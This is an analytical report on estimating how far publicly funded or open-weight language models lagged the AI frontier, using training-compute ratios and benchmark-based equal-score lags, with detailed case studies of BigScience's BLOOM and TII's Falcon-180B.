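Another rule counts models whose training compute is within a fixed factor of the largest run's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a factor of ten and projects a median of 14 to 16 such models in the coming years, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. If compute grows fivefold each year, a tenfold gap is a delay of about 17 months, so the allowed delay stays constant. The top-ten rule allows a longer delay when few developers train very large models. Epoch AI found that, since 2010, the median year had only three notable models above a tenth of the largest run.

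A model trained on a public supercomputer may rank higher by training compute than it should if Epoch AI's database is missing private runs of the same date. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists 3,545 models as of June 2026, but not all of them have compute estimates. A company that discloses nothing may be missing from the top ten, and less prominent models can take months to enter the database.

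## Turning test scores into months behind the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Anyone with access to a model can test it this way, even if its developer keeps the training secret.

A score on its own doesn't show how far a model trailed. In mid-2024, 51% on a hard science test was close to the best in the world, and two years later it would have been poor. The equal-score lag turns a score into a length of time. It runs from the release of the first frontier model to reach a score to the release of the model in question, which reaches the same score. There are five steps:

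1. Choose a test that is not saturated, meaning that the best models of the period still get a good share of the questions wrong.
2. Take every score from the same protocol: the same questions, instructions and marking method.
3. Find the first frontier model that scored at least as high as the model in question.
4. Subtract the earlier release date from the later one.
5. Repeat on several tests and report the shortest and longest lags.

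If the list of frontier models is incomplete, the measured lag is a minimum, because a missing model may have reached the same score earlier.

### Frontier scores since 2020

No single test covers 2020 to 2026, so the table below uses four measures. When Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it used the benchmarks that mattered in each period.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. It distinguishes well between models from 2020 to about 2023. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, also with four options. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest questions in a collection of mathematics competition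 problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the results it has, so it can compare models that were not run on exactly the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and gives scores for 264 models. The index has no values for GPT-3 or BLOOM.

| Released | Model | MMLU (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MATH Level 5 (%) | ECI |
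|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 44 | – | – | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86 | 33 | 21 | 126.0 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | – | 43 | 36 | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | – | 48 | 34 | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | – | 49 | 48 | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | – | 56 | 46 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | – | 61 | – | 136.6 |
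| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | – | 70 | – | – |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated (Google) | – | 58 | 67 | – |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 142.8 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 147.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | – | – | – | 153.5 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | – | 95 | – | 156.6 |
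| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 159.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 96 | – | – |

GPT-3's MMLU score comes from the researchers who created the test. GPT-4's is calculated from Matuschak's *LLaMa*, a page of notes from July 2024 that gives the scores of Meta's models and how far they were from the original GPT-4. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 on all the models up to September 2024, and for GPT-4 it used the June 2023 version. The 2026 GPQA Diamond scores come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and from Artificial Analysis, and their protocols may differ from Epoch AI's.

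The values in the ECI column come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition of the index, except o1-mini's, which comes from an edition later that year. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so values change slightly between editions. For example, o1 scores 142.8 in the May edition and 142.7 in the later one.

The table has no MMLU scores between 2020 and 2023. A model that scored 60% in 2022 would show no lag, because GPT-4, the first model in the table to pass 60%, came out later. Other frontier models had very probably passed 60% before GPT-4, so comparisons for those years need more data points.

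### A private control: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on 23 July 2024. It makes a good control because a rich company trained it on its own machines, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's estimated compute. According to TIME, a study by Epoch AI found that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that version's release in March 2023. On Matuschak's figures, it scored 88.6% on MMLU, 2 points above GPT-4, and 89.0% on HumanEval, a programming test, 22 points above GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the machine-learning coding test WeirdML, also puts the delay at more than a year.

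But 16 months is the time it took Meta to catch up with GPT-4, and by July 2024 its model was well ahead of GPT-4. Epoch AI's runs give it 51% on GPQA Diamond, against 33% for GPT-4, and 45% on MATH Level 5, against 21%. The equal-score lag asks which frontier model first reached the higher figures:

- On GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to reach 51%, on 20 June 2024, so the lag is about one month.
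- On MATH Level 5, GPT-4o was the first to reach 45%, on 13 May 2024, so the lag is a little over two months.

The MMLU scores show only that the lag was under 16 months, because Llama scored higher than GPT-4 and the table has no later scores. The estimated lag is one to two months, which is consistent with the ECI. Epoch AI rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

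Small differences in score can still change the lag by months. Repeated runs of Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points, partly because one question is worth half a point. If 48% counts as a tie, the first model to tie was Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024, and the lag grows from one month to almost five. A lag measured on a single test is therefore accurate to within a few months at best, which is a reason to use several tests.

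### What anyone could already download

The equal-score lag compares a model with the best model anyone had built. A release should also be compared with the best open-weight model already available to download on that date. If a publicly trained model scored lower, its release gave users, including malicious ones, no ability they could not already get for free.

The table lists some of the strongest open-weight models of their time, with scores from Epoch AI.

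| Released | Open-weight model | GPQA Diamond (%) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 25 | 113.1 |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 33 | 121.2 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 51 | – |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | – | 133.1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | – | 142.2 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | – | 145.8 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | – | 148.2 |
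| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | – | 151.6 |

A model released in September 2025, for example, would face GPT-5 at 150.0 on the frontier and Qwen3-235B at 145.8 among the downloadable models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far, found the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

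To test whether one model was "significantly better" than another, Epoch AI repeatedly drew benchmark results at random from its collection, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index each time. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these versions. This rule is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated ECI to be higher than the closed model's.

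The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six months is the fairer figure to compare with the equal-score lag, because that lag requires a score at least as high. Kimi K2.6 fits that range, scoring 151.6 five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed the same mark.

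Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them harder for public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable ones. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

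Estimates of the gap have changed, but so have the methods used to make them. In November 2024, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI told TIME that the best open models lagged by about a year. A year later, Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that the average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In that analysis, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

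A model with a short lag can still score well below the best models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the equal-score method to Artificial Analysis' index of model ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

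### How scores mislead

The testing protocol can reverse the order of two models. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained Apertus models with other open models on MMLU. Apertus-70B scored 65.2%, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 56.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, which is older and smaller than GPT-OSS-20B, scored 63.4%. These scores don't establish that Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 8B are better than GPT-OSS-20B.

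The researchers marked a question correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than each of the other three. This method suits base models, which have had only pretraining and may not follow an instruction to pick an answer. It also picks up small improvements during training.

But OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to write out its working before it answers, and this protocol uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything. The 56.6% therefore measures the accuracy of its immediate guesses, which is not how people use it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues relied more on written answers when they compared post-trained models, so the two sets of scores can't go into one ranking.

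Comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which has also had post-training, causes a similar error. In the Apertus comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9% on MMLU. Matuschak gives 86.0% for the 70B model, almost level with GPT-4. Comparing the 75.9% with GPT-4's 86% would show a 10-point gap, mostly because of the method. Frontier scores on MMLU rose from 44% to 86% in 34 months, an average of about 1.2 points a month, so 10 points correspond to roughly eight months of lag.

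Marking rules affect scores even when models write out their answers. Epoch AI's test program gives no credit for answers that aren't in the required form, and Epoch AI warns that models can score below random guessing as a result. In its runs, Yi-1.5-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, got 6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. That score shows that the model formatted its answers badly and is almost no evidence of how much science it knows.

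Scores that developers report themselves are usable if they come with the evaluation protocol. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its standardised runs for frontier models from 2023 to 2025, and most agreed closely.

Every test is also useful for only a limited time. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, only 8 points above guessing, and Llama 2 70B scored 25%, no better than guessing, so the test can't rank most models from before 2023. Vals AI later stopped running it on new models because scores had saturated. In September 2026, the leader in its results was Gemini 3.1 Pro, already seven months old, and the top four models were within about one point of each other, a difference too small to give a meaningful lag.

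SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, keeps old tests from distorting the comparison by using a different set of four tests for each period and setting the best result on each test to 100. By that measure, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. However, whoever picks the tests for a period can influence the result.

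Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, can inflate the model's score, and outsiders can't check a closed model for it. If a closed frontier model had been trained on the questions, it would seem to have reached a given level earlier than it did, making an uncontaminated publicly trained model look further behind than it was.

Developers can also tune a model towards a test without training on its questions, by choosing whichever recipe scores best. To guard against this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues set some tests aside and made no decisions based on them. The results on those tests broadly agreed with the results on the tests they had used during development.

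The developer usually chooses which models to compare its own with. For the pretraining comparison, Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose only open models with between 1.7 and 72 billion parameters. That is a fair way to find out whether the Apertus recipe is good for its size, but it leaves out GPT-5, which had come out a month earlier, and all other closed models. Even if a claim to be the leading fully open model is true, it doesn't show how far the model lags behind the frontier.

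### What counts as near-frontier

To count as near-frontier, a developer has to meet three marks:

- At its release, the model's compute ratio is under 10.
- Its equal-score lag is under 12 months on most of the tests with usable frontier scores.
- A later model from the same developer meets both of these marks as well.

Compute in the largest runs grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the compute mark, a ratio of 10, is looser than the 12-month lag mark. It should be looser, because better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. The 12-month limit matches the delay of open models that Cottier described in 2024 but is generous for 2026, when open-weight models trailed by four to six months. The last mark is included because one strong model could come from a single large grant that is never renewed, or from a recipe that someone else published.

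Meta's models show how demanding the marks are. Llama 3.1 405B easily passes the first two, since it lagged the frontier by one to two months and the largest known training run of 2024 used less than three times as much compute. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, fails the compute mark. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/200 as much as Grok-3's. Muse Spark, from April 2026, passes on lag because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its ECI of 155.1 only two months earlier, but there is no public estimate of its compute.

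DeepSeek-R1-0528 trailed o1 by about five months on the ECI, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, trailed o3 by seven and a half. Few people would say that DeepSeek was far from the frontier, yet both models fail the compute mark because they used less than a hundredth of Grok-3's compute. This is a weakness in the marks. A publicly trained model that missed only the compute mark would deserve credit for efficiency, although its developer might struggle to keep up if efficient methods spread to companies with far more chips.

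Other reasonable people would set these marks elsewhere. Six months would be defensible for a government that wants a model as good as those its citizens can buy, while two years might be enough for a country that mostly wants trained staff. Stricter or looser marks might change the verdict on some models, so the conclusion includes results for both.

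## BLOOM on Jean Zay, 2022

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, whose design it largely follows. The BigScience collaboration trained it on Jean Zay and released it on 12 July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. Press coverage compared the two models by size, which was a poor guide to how far BLOOM was from the frontier. BigDATAwire (2022), for example, described BLOOM as "just ahead of" GPT-3 in parameters.

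### The grant, the volunteers and the run

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, started BigScience in spring 2021, according to GENCI. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the project began once GENCI had granted it computing time on Jean Zay. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them worked directly on something the project released. Participants formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law.

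Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to help the volunteers with the training and paid for all the infrastructure apart from Jean Zay's computing time, according to its article *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues report in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) that BigScience received 18 weeks of dedicated use of 52 nodes on Jean Zay, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The team held four nodes in reserve, which left 384 chips and a budget of 1,161,216 GPU-hours. GENCI puts Jean Zay's newest A100 partition at just over 400 chips, so BigScience had practically all of it for four months. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) values the grant at about €3 million.

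The main run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, and took 1,082,990 GPU-hours, which is consistent with 384 chips running day and night. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* gives 5 million hours, but BigDATAwire describes the grant as five million CPU-hours, so CNRS was probably using a different unit.

BigScience assembled its training text, called ROOTS, from 498 datasets in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens. The team trained the model on all of it and then on 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion.

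### BLOOM's training compute

With the operation count, BLOOM's training compute is 6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 23% more than GPT-3's.

The GPU-hours provide a check on the compute estimate. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so 1.08 million hours at full speed would yield 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The estimate implies that BLOOM's chips ran at about 32% of peak, which is within the usual range. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report half of peak speed in their fastest configuration, but that figure includes arithmetic that the software repeats to save memory.

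The table compares BLOOM with the best-known large runs before its release. All compute figures come from the same formula. The sizes and token counts for GPT-3, Gopher and MT-530B come from Le Scao, Wang and colleagues' design paper, and Google reported PaLM's token count.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
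| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MT-530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

When BLOOM came out, the largest known training run was PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. PaLM used about 6.5 times as much compute as BLOOM. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, BLOOM was 14 months behind. The gap is 16 months if growth is fourfold and 12 months if it is sixfold. BLOOM meets the compute threshold for a near-frontier model because its compute ratio is under 10.

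BLOOM very probably also met Epoch AI's top-ten rule. Only four of the runs in the table were larger. The design paper lists four other models of more than 100 billion parameters, including Google's LaMDA, and all four used less compute than BLOOM. A few companies may have kept larger runs secret, but it would take six such runs to push BLOOM out of the top ten.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final training run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's work on Jean Zay, and that smaller training runs and evaluation caused the rest. The smaller runs included a trial model with 104 billion parameters, which Hugging Face's engineers worked on for several months but could not train stably.

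### Why equal parameter counts misled

A team with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large model on little text and a smaller model on more. In 2021 most developers followed *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan's team had trained many small models, measured how prediction error fell as model size, text and compute grew, and concluded that the efficient choice was a very large model trained on relatively little text. Under their rule, a team with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens.

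BigScience's own experiments similarly implied that the best use of the budget was a model with 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens. The team chose a smaller model because it wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, enough to give the less common languages a reasonable share. With that many tokens, the budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters. The team settled on 176 billion after timing 20 designs on the hardware.

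In March 2022, the month the run started, DeepMind researchers published a different rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat GPT-3, Gopher and MT-530B on a wide range of tests, although MT-530B is more than seven times its size. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, compared with GPT-3's 44%.

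*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the new rule at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM was trained on 2.1, about a tenth as many. The survey traces the earlier mistake to Kaplan and colleagues, who relied on the early part of many training runs, before the models had finished learning.

The rule also gives the size of the model BigScience could have trained with the same compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes 6 × N × 20N = 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP gives N ≈ 57 billion and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues reach a similar answer of 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

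They add that they could hardly have followed this advice even if they had known it in time. ROOTS contained only about a third of a trillion tokens, and high-quality text in many of its languages was scarce. A team with more text could have trained a better model on the same chips, so computing time was only part of the problem. BigScience responded to the new rule by repeating 25 billion tokens, but this raised the total by just 7%.

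The figure of 20 is only a guide. It minimises prediction error for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer with many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla but was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many.

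Parameter count was a sound way to compare BLOOM with GPT-3. The two models were almost the same size, had similar designs and similar amounts of training text, and were about equally accurate in English. But GPT-3's size was a poor guide to what the best models could do in 2022, because by then DeepMind had a much better model with 40% as many parameters.

### Independent scores

The best independent test of BLOOM from 2022 is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published that November. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same English-language tasks, including question answering, summarisation and the detection of abusive comments. Each prompt contained five worked examples before the question, a format that suits a base model like BLOOM.

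Le Scao, Fan and colleagues reproduce HELM's results in their paper and summarise how BLOOM did. The table adds each model's size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | English accuracy compared with BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 successor | OpenAI | not disclosed | Higher |
| TNLG v2 (MT-530B) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | Higher |
| Anthropic-LM v4-s3, instruction-tuned | Anthropic | 52 | Higher |
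| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | Higher |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | OpenAI | 175 | About the same |
| J1-Grande v1 | AI21 Labs | 17 | About the same |

A model with a tenth of BLOOM's parameters was about as accurate in English, partly because only about 30% of ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, was English by size.

HELM also gives upper limits for BLOOM's scores on two tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BLOOM scored at most 16%, as did all but two models. Those two were OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which scored 35.0%, and its programming model code-davinci-002, which scored 52.1%. On BBQ, which uses questions about people from different social groups to look for stereotypes, BLOOM scored at most 40%, as did all but three models. Of those three, text-davinci-002 scored 89.5%, and T0++, a much smaller model that BigScience had already trained to follow instructions, scored 48.4%.

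BLOOM was among the models with the lowest prediction error on three collections of English text, ahead of several models that beat it on question answering. But Liang and colleagues found that, across model families, prediction error on one of those collections was a poor guide to accuracy on tasks.

Small changes in the test could also change scores a lot. OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, when each answer had its own prompt, but 30.2% when a single prompt listed all the answers. In BigScience's own tests on a group of English language tasks, BLOOM was generally behind OPT-175B when the prompt contained no examples, but matched or beat it when the prompt contained one. HELM's ranking of the two models is better evidence because an outside team ran it on many more tasks, but the gap between the models may depend on the prompts.

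### How far behind BLOOM was

HELM found BLOOM level with GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020, so its equal-score lag on English tasks was about 26 months.

The better estimate of the lag is 26 months, because it rests on BLOOM's tie with GPT-3, and HELM's results give no reason to place BLOOM higher in English. If BLOOM had clearly beaten GPT-3, it could have been compared with a later model such as MT-530B, announced in October 2021, and the lag would have been nine months.

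The lag was shorter in programming, at just over 12 months. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test on the first try. OpenAI's Codex models, which were trained specially on code, had passed that level in July 2021, when the version with 679 million parameters solved 16.2% and the one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. Eight months after BLOOM's release, GPT-4 solved about 67%.

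BLOOM therefore lagged by more than 12 months on both measures, though only barely on programming. It does not meet the mark for test scores. Its distance from the frontier in English may have been larger than HELM measured, because Liang and colleagues had no access to Gopher or PaLM, which they expected to be quite accurate.

BLOOM compared much better with models that anyone could download. Meta's OPT-175B was more accurate on HELM, but researchers had to apply for its weights. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that its team waited months without getting approval and had to use OPT's published scores instead. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, was freely available before BLOOM and solved 15.4% of HumanEval problems on the first try, almost the same as BLOOM. With 100 tries at each problem, BLOOM solved 55.5% and GPT-NeoX 41.2%.

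BLOOM soon lost that position to GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University released later that summer. GLM-130B had a lower average prediction error than GPT-3 on a shared collection of English text. On BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, it scored 13.3 without examples, compared with 4.4 for GPT-3. With three examples, the scores were 15.1 and 13.2. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they suggest that a freely downloadable model had passed GPT-3 within weeks of BLOOM's release.

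### Was BLOOM near the frontier?

BLOOM's supporters had a reasonable case. Its training run was one of the largest of its time, within a factor of seven of the largest. A public machine had given an open collaboration enough compute to match GPT-3, which most universities could not have done. Liang and colleagues credited BLOOM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B with greatly narrowing the gap between open and closed models over the previous year. BLOOM could also work in dozens of languages that English-only models handled badly, an ability HELM did not test.

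BLOOM looks further from the frontier when judged by what users could do with it. OpenAI already sold access to text-davinci-002, which answered questions far better. BLOOM had no instruction tuning at release, and Hugging Face wrote that work on it had only just started. This mattered because the most accurate model in HELM was instruction-tuned, as was Anthropic's model, which ranked above BLOOM with less than a third as many parameters.

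Later in 2022, BigScience added the missing instruction tuning to make BLOOMZ. The team fine-tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens of questions and answers from 83 datasets in 46 languages. This was less than 4% as much text as pretraining had used, too little to make up for the text that pretraining had lacked. Without examples in the prompt, BLOOM had scored close to random guessing on several multilingual tests, and BLOOMZ did much better. But BLOOMZ solved only 12.1% of HumanEval problems on the first try, fewer than BLOOM, probably because the new training data contained little code to complete.

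BLOOM was close to the frontier in training compute but about two years behind it in English ability, which matters more for this comparison.

BigScience did not get to apply the lesson at the same scale. Hugging Face had promised "a living family of models", but BigScience does not appear to have pretrained a larger successor, so BLOOM also does not meet the criterion that requires a second strong release. By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the largest known run had used about 52 times BLOOM's compute. On BLOOM's 384 chips at the same speed, a run of that size would have taken more than 16 years.

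## Falcon, paid for by Abu Dhabi and trained on a commercial cloud

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 chips, nearly all of Jean Zay's newest partition. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips of the same type, rented from Amazon. Because it was state-funded, Falcon is a test of how close a government can get to the frontier by renting compute.

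### The institute and its money

TII opened in May 2020 and also works on cryptography, robotics and quantum computing. The Abu Dhabi government funds TII, according to Wikipedia's *Technology Innovation Institute*. Its parent body, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), sets the emirate's research strategy and pools the money for it, according to Dassault Aviation (2025), a French aircraft maker that has signed a cooperation agreement with TII.

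ATRC's leaders saw Falcon as a way to join the leading AI countries. When ATRC launched AI71, a company that builds products on Falcon, ATRC's director general, Shahab Issa Abu Shahab, said the UAE could now "compete and collaborate with frontline technology nations" in generative AI, according to Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement.

TII does not appear to have published what Falcon cost. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, at December 2023 cloud prices. Falcon-180B's final run used about 38 times that much compute, so it probably cost between $4 million and $35 million. That excludes experiments, staff and the smaller Falcon models. By comparison, GENCI's grant to BLOOM was worth about €3 million.

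### Training on rented chips

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how TII trained three models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. The team began writing its training software in August 2022, started training in December and finished in the first half of 2023. It trained all three on Amazon's cloud, which Amazon confirms in its publicity.

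The team chose the cloud because it was cheaper than "expensive dedicated HPC resources", meaning high-performance computing clusters with very fast networks. Jean Zay would have been cheaper for a research group with a free allocation there, but TII had no such grant.

The cheaper machines had a slower network between servers. Each server held eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the network carried 50 gigabits per second for each chip, compared with 200 in the best clusters. Chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network can leave them idle.

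The engineers reduced that traffic by dividing the work in three ways. The eight chips in each server split the arithmetic of every layer, because splitting a layer requires the fastest links. Eight servers formed a chain, each handling ten of the model's 80 layers and passing its results to the next.

Each chain of 64 chips held one copy of the model, and 64 copies processed different text at the same time, using all 4,096 chips.

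Renting also caused problems. Amazon did not tell customers which servers were close together, so the team measured the connection speeds between them and assigned work accordingly. After every restart, the team received a new, anonymous set of servers, so it could not avoid ones that had failed before. It therefore ran test calculations at each start to find faulty chips.

The team also designed the model to be cheap to run. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text. In a standard design of Falcon-180B's size, these take up 10 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Falcon's developers cut this to 335 megabytes by letting groups of components share the stored results. Otherwise they stayed close to the design of Google's PaLM and avoided ideas untried at large scale.

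### RefinedWeb

BigScience ran short of good text as well as computing time. TII trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as BLOOM, and did not repeat any of the text. That is about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended.

Most of the text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset that TII built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many developers believed that web text alone was too poor and had to be mixed with books, scientific papers and other selected sources. TII tried to make up for the poor quality with strict selection, in three stages:

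1. It removed pages from adult sites and others with suspect addresses, extracted the main text and kept only pages in English. About 48% of documents remained.
2. It discarded pages with unusual lengths or too many symbols, and deleted leftovers such as navigation buttons. About 23% remained.
3. It removed near-copies of whole documents, then passages that appeared word for word elsewhere. About 12% remained.

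This left about 5 trillion tokens of English. To test the quality of this text, the team trained small models of the same design on different datasets and compared their average accuracy on a set of language tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%, compared with 53.4% for one trained on The Pile, a popular collection of selected sources. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 59.8% and 57.9%. Scores varied by about 0.7 points from run to run, so the advantage over The Pile is probably real. The lead over C4, an older web dataset, was half a point or less and could be chance.

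*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) concludes that filtered web text alone can match selected sources. The evidence covers small models and ordinary language tasks. It provides little information about programming, since web pages contain little code.

The final mixture was 84% web text, with small amounts of books, online conversations, code and technical writing. Only 8% of the total was in languages other than English, all of them European. Almazrouei and colleagues considered only languages in the Latin alphabet, so the training data had no dedicated Arabic text, even though Falcon was an Arab government's flagship model.

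### Falcon-180B's training compute

Almazrouei and colleagues report that training Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimating six operations per parameter per training token gives about the same total, 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24.

At 40% utilisation, this computation would take 8.4 million A100-hours, or about 85 days on 4,096 A100s. That is slightly more than the 8 million GPU-hours that the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge later divided among four winners. BLOOM's 384 chips, at the speed they reached in 2022, would have taken more than three years.

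When Falcon-180B came out, the largest known training run was GPT-4's, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That gives Falcon-180B a compute ratio of about 5.3, within the near-frontier limit of 10. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, Falcon-180B was 12 months behind. The dates of the largest runs are consistent with that estimate. Falcon-180B used about 1.5 times as much compute as PaLM, from April 2022, but less than GPT-4, from March 2023, so the frontier passed its level between six and 17 months before its release.

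Falcon-180B came 14 months after BLOOM and used almost ten times as much compute. The largest run of BLOOM's time had used 6.5 times as much compute as BLOOM, and Falcon-180B barely narrowed that gap because the largest runs had grown almost as much.

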